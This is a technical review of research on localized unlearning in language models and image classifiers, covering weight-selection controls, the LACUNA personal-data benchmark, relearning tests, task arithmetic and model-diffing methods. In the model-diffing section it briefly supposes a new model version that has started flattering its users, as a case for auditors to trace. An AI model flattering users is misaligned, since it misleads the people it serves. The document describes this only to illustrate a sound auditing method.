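Unlearning usually removes some of a model's other knowledge too, so one method can look better than another just because it stopped earlier. To avoid this, the researchers first trained each model until it had forgotten nearly everything in the forget set. They then mixed its weights with those of the original model in 21 proportions, from all original to all unlearned, and measured forgetting and retention for each mixture.

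Their first measure builds on extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete word for word when given the beginning. If a model must be given the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to produce the other 15, its extraction strength is 0.75. They plotted extraction strength on the retain set against forgetting, which is 1 minus extraction strength on the forget set, and used the area under the curve as their trade-off score. A method that erased the forget set and nothing else would score close to 1.

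The second measure is the forget quality of each method's mixture at the point where general usefulness has fallen to 95% of the original, so all methods are compared at the same loss of usefulness. Forget quality comes from a statistical test of whether the model treats right and wrong answers about the forgotten authors as a model retrained without those authors would. The score is the logarithm of the test's p-value, so 0 means no detectable difference and lower numbers mean the two models are easier to tell apart.

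| Vectors trained | Trade-off area, LLaMA | Trade-off area, OLMo | Forget quality at 95% usefulness, LLaMA | Forget quality at 95% usefulness, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 | −14.9 | −14.1 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 | −16.8 | −14.4 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 | −16.6 | −15.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 | −16.0 | −16.5 |
| No unlearning | – | – | −20.4 | −21.1 |

Random vectors did best in all four columns, but some of the differences are very small. In a similar experiment with 5% of the vectors, the trade-off area for random selections varied by about 0.004 between runs, as much as the gap between random and WAGLE on LLaMA. WAGLE's area was slightly higher than random in that experiment (0.526 against 0.521) and in another with a different unlearning method (0.498 against 0.493), but its forget quality at 95% usefulness was worse both times. The results therefore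 show no clear benefit from WAGLE on LLaMA, but they don't establish that random selection is better.

The comparison may also have put two of the methods at a disadvantage. WAGLE was designed to score single weights, and MemFlex to select LoRA modules. To score a whole vector with WAGLE, the researchers averaged the scores of its weights, which lets positive and negative scores cancel. Molchanov and colleagues had found that a similar way of combining scores was a poor guide to which neurons matter.

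Lee, Hwang and colleagues answered this objection for WAGLE by repeating the test on LLaMA with single weights, as in the original method. WAGLE's selection again did no better than random weights, with an area of 0.532 against 0.536 and forget quality of −13.5 against −11.4. However, the original method trains 80% of the weights, so a random 80% includes about four fifths of the weights WAGLE selects. They did not retest MemFlex in its original form.

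Activations and WAGLE probably select vectors that have more influence on the answers than random ones do. The researchers adjusted the learning rate until each model had forgotten almost everything, and on LLaMA these two methods needed only a sixth of the rate used for random vectors. But the selected vectors seem to influence the retained answers as well, so changing them doesn't improve the trade-off.

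### Unlearning in the correct place

Poor selection could explain these results, so the second experiment removed the need for selection. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the retain set only, which produced the model that perfect unlearning should recover. They then picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set. They ran unlearning twice from the resulting model, once on the vectors that had learned the forget set and once on a different random 10%.

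The experiments used four unlearning objectives. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of those answers relative to the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to raise the probability of "I don't know" relative to the original answer. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal state on forget-set questions towards a fixed random direction. The table gives the trade-off area, averaged over five runs.

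| Objective | LLaMA, correct vectors | LLaMA, other vectors | OLMo, correct vectors | OLMo, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The correct vectors did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. They did better in five of eight comparisons of forget quality at 95% usefulness. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.31). The researchers also tried NPO on LUME, a set of invented personal records such as phone numbers, and again found no significant difference (0.482 for the correct vectors and 0.473 for others).

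A high p-value doesn't establish that two locations are equally good, and the researchers did not run an equivalence test like the one used for SalUn's masks. Their significance tests also reshuffle points along the trade-off curves, but points on the same curve aren't independent because they are all mixtures of the same two models.

The sizes of the differences are more convincing. No average difference in area exceeded 0.007, and across all eight comparisons the correct vectors scored 0.0003 lower on average. By contrast, the choice of objective changed the area by about 0.13 on LLaMA and 0.20 on OLMo. Any advantage of the correct location on this measure is probably small for TOFU. The LUME result is much less certain because it rests on three runs whose scores varied by 0.02 to 0.03.

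### How other weights can cancel stored knowledge

The four objectives depend only on the model's answers or, for RMU, on its internal state in one layer. They don't direct the correct vectors back to their old values, so they might not benefit from the correct location. The researchers therefore tried a more direct objective on LLaMA. It trains the selected vectors to make every MLP layer's output match the same layer's output in the model that was never trained on the forget set. Restoring the correct vectors to their old values would achieve this perfectly.

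They report that other vectors reproduced the outputs about as well as the correct ones. They base this on the similar-looking forgetting and retention curves of the correct vectors and three other random selections. They do not report how far the layer outputs remained from their targets.

A layer's output is the sum of its value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, so a change to one vector can cancel a change to another. Suppose training on the forget set adds d to neuron A's vector. If A's activation is 2 on a question about an author in the forget set, the layer's output shifts by 2d. If neuron B's activation is 1 on the same question, subtracting 2d from B's vector cancels the shift, even though A's vector still includes d.

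On other questions where B is active and A isn't, the edit to B moves the output away from its correct value. Editing other vectors should therefore harm retained knowledge more, but this expected harm did not appear. One possible explanation is that training, with thousands of vectors to adjust, finds a combination of edits with small side effects.

### Can many sets of weights produce the same forgetting?

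Lee, Hwang and colleagues infer that unlearning does not depend on one particular set of weights, and that changing any of many sets could produce the same result. If so, successful unlearning with one set would not show that those weights had held the knowledge, as is also the case when editing facts. This would undermine a common argument for localized unlearning.

The experiments support this only for large sets scattered evenly over the MLP layers, since every set in the second experiment was of that kind. In image classifiers, Torkzadehmahani et al. found that resetting and retraining only the deepest layers barely removed the forget set unless those layers made up most of the network. Resetting and retraining the shallowest layers worked better but lowered accuracy on new images. The correct location might also matter more with 1% of the vectors instead of 10%, because there would be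 fewer ways to cancel what the model had learned.

The design may also have reduced the advantage of the correct location. The vectors that learned the forget set were chosen at random and already contributed to the model's other knowledge, so changing them could disturb that knowledge as much as changing any other random 10%. In ordinary training, new facts might be stored in weights that matter less for everything else, and finding those weights would then help more. The facts might equally be spread through the whole network, including the attention weights, which the researchers left out because they assumed that knowledge is mainly in the MLPs.

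They also excluded unlearning methods that train on the retain set, arguing that a company may no longer have those data. Many practical methods use them, so a good location could still help when retained examples guide the training. None of the methods tested came close to the retrained model. In the second experiment, the best forget quality at 95% usefulness was −8.6, where 0 would be a match. A correct location might help more with a method that could make full use of it.

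The main limitation is that every measure depends on the model's answers. When the researchers unlearned in the wrong place, they froze the vectors that had learned the forget set, so those vectors still held whatever they had stored when the model could answer the questions. Yet the scores were the same as after unlearning in the correct place. Either unlearning in the correct place also left the information recoverable, or the scores cannot detect the difference.

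A relearning test like Guo and colleagues' retraining on half of the athletes could help decide between these explanations. Lee, Hwang and colleagues did not run one, so their result applies to a company that wants a model to stop giving certain answers, but it does not show whether location matters for removing the information itself. Boglioni and colleagues later ran such a test after edits to the correct weights.

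### Resetting the selected weights in image classifiers

Other researchers report that selecting the right weights does improve unlearning. Torkzadehmahani et al. ran the most careful control, using image classifiers. Their method scores each weight by multiplying it by its gradient on the forget set, then averages the highest scores in each channel (image networks' counterpart of a neuron). It resets the top-scoring channels to fresh starting values and retrains them on the retained photos.

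They compared their selection with two others, SalUn's gradient mask and CritMem. CritMem resets one channel at a time until the model misclassifies a photo, and repeats this for every photo in the forget set. For each selection, they also built a random one that matched it in the number of weights or channels taken from each layer. The first two results columns show how much more accurate the model remained on the forget set than a retrained model, so lower is better. The last two show how much lower its test accuracy was than the retrained model's.

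| Selection (16% of weights) | Excess accuracy on forget set, selected | Excess accuracy on forget set, random | Test accuracy lost, selected | Test accuracy lost, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritMem | 13.3 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| SalUn's gradient mask | 8.3 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Weight times gradient, by channel | 2.9 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

All three selections forgot more than their random counterparts, by 5 to 6 percentage points. Torkzadehmahani et al. conclude that this shows "beyond doubt" that localized unlearning works because it finds the critical weights. But all three also lost more test accuracy. Resetting influential weights would probably damage everything the model does, including its accuracy on the forget set. Without a full trade-off curve, we can't rule out that resetting more randomly selected weights would have worked as well. For the new method, however, the extra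 loss of 0.7 points in test accuracy is small compared with the 5.7-point gain in forgetting.

In the random columns, CritMem's counterpart left 18.6 points of excess accuracy, and the new method's left 8.6. Both selected whole channels at random, and they differed mainly in how many they took from each layer. In this comparison, the distribution over layers made a difference of 10 points, more than the choice of channels within each layer did.

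The researchers also tested whether the score has to be based on the forget set. When the forget set was a random sample of all classes, the model's accuracy on it ended 0.7 points below the retrained model's with their score, and 1.3 points below when they ranked channels by weight size alone, which ignores the forget set. With photos from only two classes, the gaps were 1.6 and 6.0 points. When they instead computed weight times gradient on the whole training set, the model ended 2.5 points more accurate than the retrained one. The forget set therefore seems to improve the selection when its photos differ from the rest, but part of the benefit comes from finding weights that matter for any photo.

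### Scaling the change to each weight

Task arithmetic is a faster way to unlearn. One fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set alone, measures how much each weight changes, and subtracts those changes from the full model. This often removes too much. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, therefore multiply each change by a number between 0 and 1 before subtracting it:

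|g₁| / (|g₁| + |g₂|)

As before, g₁ and g₂ are the weight's gradients on the forget and retain sets. The number is close to 1 when the weight matters mainly for the forget set and close to 0 when it matters mainly for the retain set. A second version, called Fisher, squares both gradients.

The two versions don't provide independent evidence about which weights matter. According to the paper's formula, Fisher here is the square of the average gradient, not the average of the squared gradients, and squaring changes the values but not the order of the weights.

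The next table shows results for Llama-3.2 1B after it unlearned 10% of TOFU.

| Changes subtracted | Forget quality | General usefulness | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | −12.5 | 0.451 | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Half of every change | −2.8 | 0.548 | 0.082 | 0.309 |
| Scaled by gradient | −1.1 | 0.542 | 0.071 | 0.266 |
| Scaled by Fisher | −1.7 | 0.548 | 0.077 | 0.295 |
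| Retrained model | 0 | 0.591 | 0.059 | 0.746 |

Scaling the changes by gradient worked much better than subtracting them in full. But halving every change, which requires no information about location, achieved about 85% of the gain in forget quality and all of the gain in usefulness. It also preserved slightly more of the retain set, but forgot slightly less.

The gradients helped more when the model had to forget only 1% of the data. In that case, halving the changes worsened forget quality from −0.4 to −1.5, while scaling them by gradient kept it at −0.3 and still raised extraction strength on the retain set from 0.358 to 0.551. So the gradients probably contribute something. But the table includes only one constant factor, one half, and Cai and colleagues found that the best constant gives reasonable results but is hard to choose. Comparing the methods across the whole trade-off curve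 would show how much of the benefit remains.

They also tried random numbers between 0 and 1. On the 10% task, forget quality averaged −14.0 and varied by about 4 between runs. That much variation is surprising, because if each of a billion weights had its own random number, the overall effect should have been nearly the same every time. Perhaps each run used a single random number for all the weights, in which case the control varied the strength of the edit and not its location. A better control, which the paper does not include, would shuffle the gradient-based numbers among the weights, keeping their distribution the same.

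Another of their experiments suggests that the knowledge is not confined to the weights that score highest for forgetting. Raising both gradients to the eighth power makes the scaling nearly all-or-nothing, so the subtraction mainly affects weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Extraction strength on the retain set rose to 0.493, but forget quality fell to −9.8. Much of the earlier forgetting apparently came from changing weights that also matter for retained answers.

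Rounding a model's weights to save memory is one way forgotten information can return. Cai and colleagues tested this and found that rounding raised extraction strength on the forget set only from 0.072 to 0.095 on average. They did not test relearning.

### Training three quarters of the layers

*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* uses weight times gradient to choose whole layers for unlearning. The researchers ranked all of a model's weights by their scores on TOFU's forget set, averaged the ranks within each layer, and unlearned only in the 75% of layers that ranked highest. They tried ranking weights by lowest score, highest score and largest absolute score. For the unlearning, they used gradient difference, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set.

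The truth ratio in the table is higher when the model assigns similar probabilities to right and wrong answers about the forgotten authors. The researchers treat a higher ratio as better forgetting.

| Layers trained | Usefulness, LLaMA3.2-3B | Truth ratio, LLaMA3.2-3B | Usefulness, Gemma3-12B | Truth ratio, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.565 | 0.497 | 0.532 | 0.289 |
| 75%, lowest scores | 0.578 | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.311 |
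| 75%, highest scores | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.567 | 0.340 |
| 75%, largest regardless of sign | 0.562 | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.360 |

Training fewer layers improved nearly every result and was 1.2 times as fast on LLaMA and 2.6 times as fast on Gemma. The researchers attribute the better unlearning to concentrating the updates on the layers that hold the information. But they did not test training a random 75% of the layers, which might also have done less damage than training them all.

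The first two rankings, by lowest score and by highest score, partly substitute for the missing control. Each is the reverse of the other, both for individual weights and for layer averages. If the researchers ranked the layers as the paper describes, each version froze the quarter of layers that the other ranked first. The two sets of trained layers therefore overlapped as little as sets of that size can, yet both versions improved on training every layer, and their results on LLaMA were almost identical.

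Using the third ranking led to more forgetting in both models, so size regardless of sign may still be a useful guide. But the paper's other measure of forgetting compares the unlearned model with the model before unlearning rather than with a retrained one. A higher value shows only that the model's responses changed more, which could also happen if unlearning damaged them.

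## Unlearning personal data stored in known weights

Lee and colleagues knew which weights had learned the forget set, but they judged unlearning only by the model's answers. In July 2026, Boglioni and colleagues released LACUNA, a pair of language models that learned invented people's personal data in known weights. The researchers tested whether unlearning methods change those weights and whether the data come back after further training. Existing methods changed those weights hardly more than any others. The models leaked the fewest email addresses afterwards when the method was given the list of these weights, but that method also used a different training objective, so the experiment does not show that targeting the right weights was the reason.

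### An answer key that does not depend on a score

Checking an unlearning method against an importance score shows only whether the two agree, because the score itself may be wrong. For example, SalUn's gradient mask would have looked more than 90% correct when judged against the Fisher mask, yet training a random half of the weights worked about as well.

LACUNA chooses which weights will store the personal data before training the model on it. The earlier injection test also chose the location in advance, but it trained whole neurons on only one sentence. Boglioni and colleagues assigned the data to individual weights and mixed that data with ordinary text.

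### How the models learned the data

They started from two open models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights and OLMo 3 with 7 billion. The personal data came from PANORAMA, a collection of invented profiles written up as encyclopedia-style articles, social media posts, reviews and similar texts. They trained the models on 1.4 billion tokens of such text about 1,200 of the invented people, 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about the same people, and 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text.

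They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Nearly all weights were eligible. The exceptions were those in the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer blocks. Text about a person could update only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text updated every weight. Three groups supplied the data to forget and the other three supplied the data to keep, so each set was stored in 15% of the eligible weights.

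This controls which weights learn the data but does not isolate them from the rest of the model. The other weights kept training on ordinary text and may have come to depend on the weights that store the data, as Ghosal and colleagues found with repeated text.

With 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorized enough of the data to be useful, so 5% was the smallest share that worked. The weights themselves don't reveal where the data is stored. A classifier trained to recognize which weights belonged to a mask scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing.

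A final round of training, which changed only the last two blocks, taught the models to answer questions about 150 of the people. The unlearning tests cover email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. Each test has 100 people to forget and 100 to keep, all chosen because the model could answer questions about them correctly.

The data to forget and the data to keep are always of different kinds, because some methods did badly when both were the same kind, such as email addresses. This makes the task easier, because a model that stopped giving out any email addresses would pass, even though a company that deletes one customer's address normally wants to keep the others.

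### Localization precision

Localization precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight that stores the personal data gets a higher change score than a randomly chosen weight that doesn't. It is 0.5 if unlearning changes weights regardless of where the data is stored, and 1 if every weight that stores the data scores above every other weight.

The change score can take several forms. Let d₁ be how much learning the data changed a weight, and d₂ how much unlearning then changed it.

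- The magnitude score is |d₂|, the size of the change.
- The reversal score is −d₁d₂, which is positive when unlearning moves the weight back towards its old value.
- The contrast score is |d₂| − |d₂′|, where d₂′ is the change when the same method runs on a reference model that did not store the data in those particular weights.

Suppose learning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and unlearning lowered it to 0.51. The magnitude score is 0.02, and the reversal score is 0.03 × 0.02, or 0.0006. If the same weight moved by 0.015 in the reference model, the contrast score is 0.005.

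Boglioni and colleagues also tried variants of these scores and a combination of all of them. For each method and kind of data, they report whichever gave the highest precision, so a low result can't be due to an unlucky choice among these scores.

### Forgetting without finding the weights

They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, like ROME, edits the output matrices of MLPs, in this test in five of the lower layers. MemFlex, from *To Forget or Not?* (2024), selected whole modules in this test instead of single vectors. SimNPO simplifies NPO by removing the comparison with the original model. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) ranked SimNPO best of eight unlearning methods but noted limitations in the ranking procedure.

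The fourth method, OracleGrad, was given the location of the data to forget and could change only the 15% of weights that stored it. It used gradient difference, which trains on the forget and retain sets together.

SimNPO made the 1B model forget email addresses almost as thoroughly as OracleGrad did. MemFlex was less effective, and AlphaEdit was the least effective. Localization precision was 0.500 for AlphaEdit and MemFlex, 0.515 for SimNPO and 0.915 for OracleGrad. The figures for the other kinds of data differed from these by at most 0.002.

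OracleGrad has high precision by construction, since it can change only the weights that store the data. Its precision is below 1 probably because some of those weights never changed. If the magnitude score was the best one, all unchanged weights tie at zero and the precision is (1 + p)/2, where p is the share of storing weights that changed. A precision of 0.915 would then mean that 83% of them changed.

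SimNPO's 0.515 means that the storing weight scores higher in about 515 of 1,000 random pairs. Even this slight difference doesn't seem specific to the data being removed. When the researchers also counted as correct the weights that stored the data to keep, SimNPO's precision rose to 0.519. If both kinds of storing weight scored equally high, precision for the forget weights alone should be about 0.516, very close to the measured value, because the weights storing the data to keep make up 15 of the remaining 85 percentage points.

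The way LACUNA scatters the data makes a result near 0.5 likely for any method that follows the gradient. For a weight that carries input j to neuron i, the gradient on one token is

xⱼ · eᵢ

where xⱼ is the value of the input and eᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's weighted sum. Neither factor depends on whether that particular weight stored the data. Storing weights and other weights sit side by side in the same rows and columns, so the gradient has little reason to favour one over the other.

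Methods that choose whole layers or modules face a similar problem, because each module contains about the same share of storing weights. Boglioni and colleagues checked precision within the modules that AlphaEdit and MemFlex edited and found no improvement. They also assigned the data to whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorized it about as well. Measuring precision in those models would show whether existing methods can find storage that follows the network's structure.

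### The 7B results

The next table shows the share of tokens in the forgotten answers that the 7B model still predicted correctly, so lower is better. The MMLU column gives the change in score on the general knowledge test in percentage points, as a range over the four kinds of data.

| Method | Email | Phone | Birth city | Driver's licence | Change in MMLU | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
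| AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 29.5% | 46.5% | 14.3% | +0.1 to +0.4 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6% | 9.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% | −1.5 to +0.6 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% | −30.8 to −25.1 | 0.512 to 0.516 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | −1.5 to +0.7 | 0.910 to 0.911 |

By this measure, MemFlex removed as much as OracleGrad without finding the weights that stored the data. But it did more harm to the data it was supposed to keep. Although the model's most likely token on that data was still correct, the probability of the whole answer fell to between 0% and 25%, compared with more than 99% for OracleGrad.

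SimNPO lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points. A model this damaged may fail to give an email address because it has become worse at answering questions, which makes SimNPO's forgetting on the 7B model hard to interpret. OracleGrad preserved the model's general abilities, though training only 15% of the weights might have limited the damage whichever weights were chosen.

### Whether the data return

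A relearning test checks whether a model still contains information that it no longer gives. Researchers take independent facts that unlearning should have removed, train the model on some of them, and test it on the others. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* explains that because the facts are independent, this training cannot teach the model the others, so if they return, the model must still have contained them.

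Boglioni and colleagues used a milder version. They briefly trained each unlearned model on data it had memorized about other people, which the unlearning had not targeted. They then counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details the model gave correctly at least once in 200 attempts.

After this training, the models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked email addresses for a large part of the forget set. SimNPO leaked fewer and OracleGrad the fewest. But SimNPO and OracleGrad were equally resistant to leaking phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, although their precision was very different. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model, even though its precision was exactly at chance.

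Models unlearned with SimNPO and with OracleGrad leaked the same people's driver's licence data, a Jaccard index of 1. The sets were small, but the match suggests that some people's data are harder to remove whichever weights a method changes. The 7B model leaked much less than the 1B model overall. The researchers can't tell whether larger models are more resistant or whether their test was too weak to recover the data.

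OracleGrad's advantage over SimNPO therefore appears on email addresses, which are also easier to guess. An address often contains its owner's name, so a model trained on other people's addresses might produce a correct one without having stored it. Birth cities can also be guessed, especially with 200 attempts. Guessing is much less likely to explain the leak of a random licence number. Running the same test on a model never trained on the forgotten people's data would show how many of the leaks were guesses.

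### Other explanations for the lower leakage

Boglioni and colleagues conclude from a comparison of four methods that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust, but three of those methods have almost the same precision. SimNPO leaked far fewer email addresses than MemFlex, although their precision differed by only 0.015, so something other than precision must matter a good deal.

One possible explanation is the training objective. SimNPO strongly lowers an answer's probability while that probability is still high, and does so more weakly as it falls. Gradient difference keeps strongly lowering the probability even after the answer has become very unlikely. OracleGrad might therefore have suppressed the addresses more, which would make them harder to recover even if it had changed other weights.

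The settings also differed. On the 1B model, OracleGrad gave the forget set five times as much weight as the retain set, while SimNPO gave it 300 times as much. Both ran for 200 passes through the data, compared with 20 for MemFlex. The researchers tuned each method separately, which is reasonable for comparing complete methods, but it means any difference in leakage could have several causes.

The experiments lack a control that applies gradient difference to a random 15% of the weights. The appendix describes tuning OracleGrad with and without training on the retain set, but always with the correct mask, and it includes no run with the same objective on other weights. So the lower leakage could come from training the correct weights, from using gradient difference, or from training only a small part of the model.

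### Comparison with the earlier negative result

Lee and colleagues did run the same objectives on correct and incorrect weights and found no benefit from the correct ones. The two studies differ in several other ways.

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that stores the data | Outgoing vectors of MLP neurons | Single weights in attention and MLP parts |
| Share that stores the forget set | 10% of vectors | 15% of eligible weights |
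| Where the model learned the data to keep | All weights | A separate 15% of eligible weights |
| Unlearning objective | Four, none using the retain set | Gradient difference, using the retain set |
| Correct location compared with | Other vectors, same objective | Other methods, other objectives |
| Outcome | Answers only | Answers and a relearning test |

The findings largely agree on the model's answers. SimNPO on the 1B model and MemFlex on the 7B model forgot about as much as OracleGrad, while changing the weights that stored the data and the other weights almost equally. One would expect this if many different sets of weights can suppress the same answer.

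Boglioni and colleagues cite the earlier study as evidence that successful unlearning does not depend on targeting the weights that localization techniques select. This understates the study's challenge to their own conclusion, because Lee and colleagues also tested the true location.

LACUNA gives the correct location an advantage it lacked in the earlier study. The weights that OracleGrad trains learned none of the personal data it should keep, so it can change them more freely. In the earlier study, the correct vectors had learned both the data to remove and the data to keep. If ordinary training stores different people's data in overlapping weights, the earlier design is more realistic in this respect.

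The two studies could truly disagree only about whether the data return, which Lee and colleagues did not test.

### Better results without better localization

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, compared several ways of selecting weights on LACUNA's 7B model under the same objective. They selected whole outgoing vectors of MLP neurons, used the same number of weights for each method, and calculated each result as the amount forgotten minus the damage to other abilities. They did the same on data derived from TOFU with two other models. The table gives each method's result minus that of random selection, so a positive number means that the method did better than random. The results for the two datasets are on different scales.

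| Score used to select vectors | LACUNA, NPO | LACUNA, SimNPO | TOFU data, NPO | TOFU data, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | +1.07 | +0.55 | −0.036 | −0.148 |
| WAGLE | +1.15 | +0.44 | −0.132 | −0.291 |
| MemFlex | +1.27 | +0.71 | −0.090 | −0.203 |
| Relative Fisher | +0.26 | +0.57 | +0.001 | +0.008 |

On the TOFU data, random vectors beat activation, WAGLE and MemFlex, as Lee and colleagues had found. On LACUNA, all four scores beat random selection. Evidently, whether a score helps depends on the data and models.

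The LACUNA gains probably do not come from better localization. The weights that store the data to forget are scattered at random through every eligible matrix, so they make up about 15% of any large selection of whole vectors, except in the last two blocks, which contain none. The vectors selected by the scores must have been better to edit for some other reason, such as having more influence on the forgotten answers than on other text.

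In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts through either added LoRA weights or the model's own weights. Their score for identifying which weights stored a fact reached 0.98, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as localization precision. They then ran NPO on each set of weights. Training the LoRA weights worked better for 35 of 36 facts, and only 17 facts were stored in the weights that were better to edit.

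LoRA won nearly every time, so if the model stored half the facts each way, a match rate near one half follows almost automatically. The result shows that the better place to edit need not be where the fact is stored. It doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from editing where the fact is stored, and it covers the immediate result of unlearning, not whether the facts return.

### The experiment that would decide

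LACUNA's models and masks provide most of what a direct test needs. Researchers could run gradient difference on the correct 15% of weights, on several random sets of the same size that exclude the correct weights, and on all the weights. The random sets should exclude the weights that store the data the model should keep, since otherwise the correct weights would have an advantage unrelated to the forgotten data. Running SimNPO on the same sets would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the location.

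The researchers would need to adjust the strength of each run until the models had forgotten equally and retained equally before applying the relearning test. A model never trained on data about the forgotten people would give the rate of lucky guesses. Guo and colleagues made this kind of comparison for facts about athletes, with random and unrestricted edits as controls, but they had to infer where the model stored the facts.

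If editing the correct weights leaked less data than editing random ones, at equal forgetting and retention, the choice of weights would matter for removing data even though it barely affects the answers. If both leaked equally, OracleGrad's low leakage would more likely be due to its objective or the strength of its unlearning. Repeating the test on Lee and colleagues' models, where the vectors storing the data to forget had also learned the data to keep, would show whether any benefit depends on LACUNA's separation of the two.

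## Finding what fine-tuning changed

Boglioni and colleagues chose in advance which weights would learn the data, so they could check the changed weights against a known answer. In ordinary model diffing, an auditor compares two versions of a model without such an answer. The wiki entry *Model Diffing* explains the name by analogy with software, where programmers review an update by reading only what changed.

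A company that has already tested one version of a model could compare it with the next and concentrate on what is new. But an audit also needs to show which weight changes caused a given change in behavior. If the new version has started flattering its users, auditors must find the changes that cause the flattery among perhaps billions of unrelated ones.

### Large changes and large effects

The weight that changes most during fine-tuning may not be the one whose change affects the loss most. Suppose fine-tuning moves weight A by 0.05 and weight B by 0.002, and the loss gradients are 0.01 for A and 1.0 for B. To a first approximation, A's change alters the loss by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and B's alters it by 0.002 × 1.0 = 0.002. Ranking the weights by size of change would put A first, even though B's change has four times the effect on the loss.

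A large difference in weights can have no effect. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that reordering the neurons in an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the model computes. The difference between the old and new weight matrices would still be large.

Diffing methods often rely on the size of weight changes anyway, because calculating an effect on the loss requires examples of the behaviour, and an auditor may not know what behaviour to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan partly avoid this problem by looking for directions that combine many weights. If a layer's weights change by ΔW and its input is a, its output changes by ΔW·a. The main directions of ΔW can produce the largest changes in output, but only for inputs that line up with them, and the result may have little effect on later layers.

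### Dividing the effect among the weights

When the behaviour is known, integrated gradients can divide its change among the weights. The old model takes the place of the usual starting point of zero. Let Δᵢ be the change in weight i, and move all the weights together in a straight line from their old values (t = 0) to their new ones (t = 1). By the chain rule, the loss L changes along the line at the rate

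dL/dt = Σ gᵢ(t)Δᵢ

where gᵢ(t) is the gradient for weight i at that point. Adding this up over the whole line gives

L(new) − L(old) = Σ Δᵢ × (average of gᵢ(t) along the line)

Each term in the sum is one weight's share of the change in loss. The shares add up exactly to that change even if the gradients vary along the line, unlike the simple estimates for A and B. In practice, researchers calculate the gradient at a limited number of points on the line, so the total is very close rather than exact.

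But the shares depend on the path. Suppose the strength of a behaviour is the product of two weights, x and y, and fine-tuning raises both from 0 to 1.

| Path from old to new weights | Share of x | Share of y |
|---|---|---|
| Both move together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x moves first, then y | 0 | 1 |
| y moves first, then x | 1 | 0 |

Moving x first has no effect because y is still zero, so y gets all the credit. Every row adds up to 1, and we can't tell from the two models which row is correct. The straight line is convenient, but training rarely follows it and may never have produced the models along it.

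### The swap test

A more direct check is to move the selected changes between the two versions. If copying them into the old model produces the new behaviour, they are sufficient. If undoing them in the new model removes the behaviour, they are necessary, at least while the other changes remain in place. These are the retention and reversion tests of Liao and colleagues. With O and N as the old and new models' scores, K as the score of the old model with the selected changes added, and U as the score of the new model without them:

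share recovered = (K − O) / (N − O)

share lost = (N − U) / (N − O)

Copying measures the effect of the selected changes on a path where they come first, and undoing measures their effect on a path where they come last. In the example with x and y, copying x alone recovers none of the effect of fine-tuning, but undoing x removes all of it.

Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the last six blocks of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognize patterns in financial charts. Accuracy rose from 13.6% to 98.5%. When they undid the changes to the attention weights that determine what content attention carries, accuracy stayed at 98.5%. But keeping only those changes gave 82.2%, which recovers 81% of the improvement. Keeping only the MLP changes recovered 99% of the improvement.

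A sufficiency result means little without a random control. The attention changes recovered 74.5% of the improvement in loss, but ten random selections of the same number of weights each recovered about 55.5%, nearly three quarters as much. The gap was wider for a model trained to recognize aircraft, at 50.4% for the attention changes and 28% for the random selections. The random selections were not matched for the size of the changes, which could explain part of the attention weights' advantage.

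The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. Undoing the attention changes in the chart model did not reduce accuracy, but it narrowed the average gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer from 7.6 to 6.1. The changes were contributing to the full model, but accuracy was too coarse a measure to show it.

Redundancy can make both tests miss a change that matters. Suppose a behaviour appears only when change R is combined with either P or Q.

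| Changes present | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| P, Q and R | Yes |
| Q and R (P undone) | Yes |
| P only (P copied to the old model) | No |
| P and R | Yes |
| R only (P and Q undone) | No |

P seems neither necessary nor sufficient, although it can do the same job as Q. Testing changes in combination would reveal this, but 100 groups of changes already form 4,950 pairs. Undoing a change can also make it look necessary when it isn't, if other weights have come to depend on it. Ghosal and colleagues suggest this happened in their models.

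### Small subnetworks in reinforcement learning

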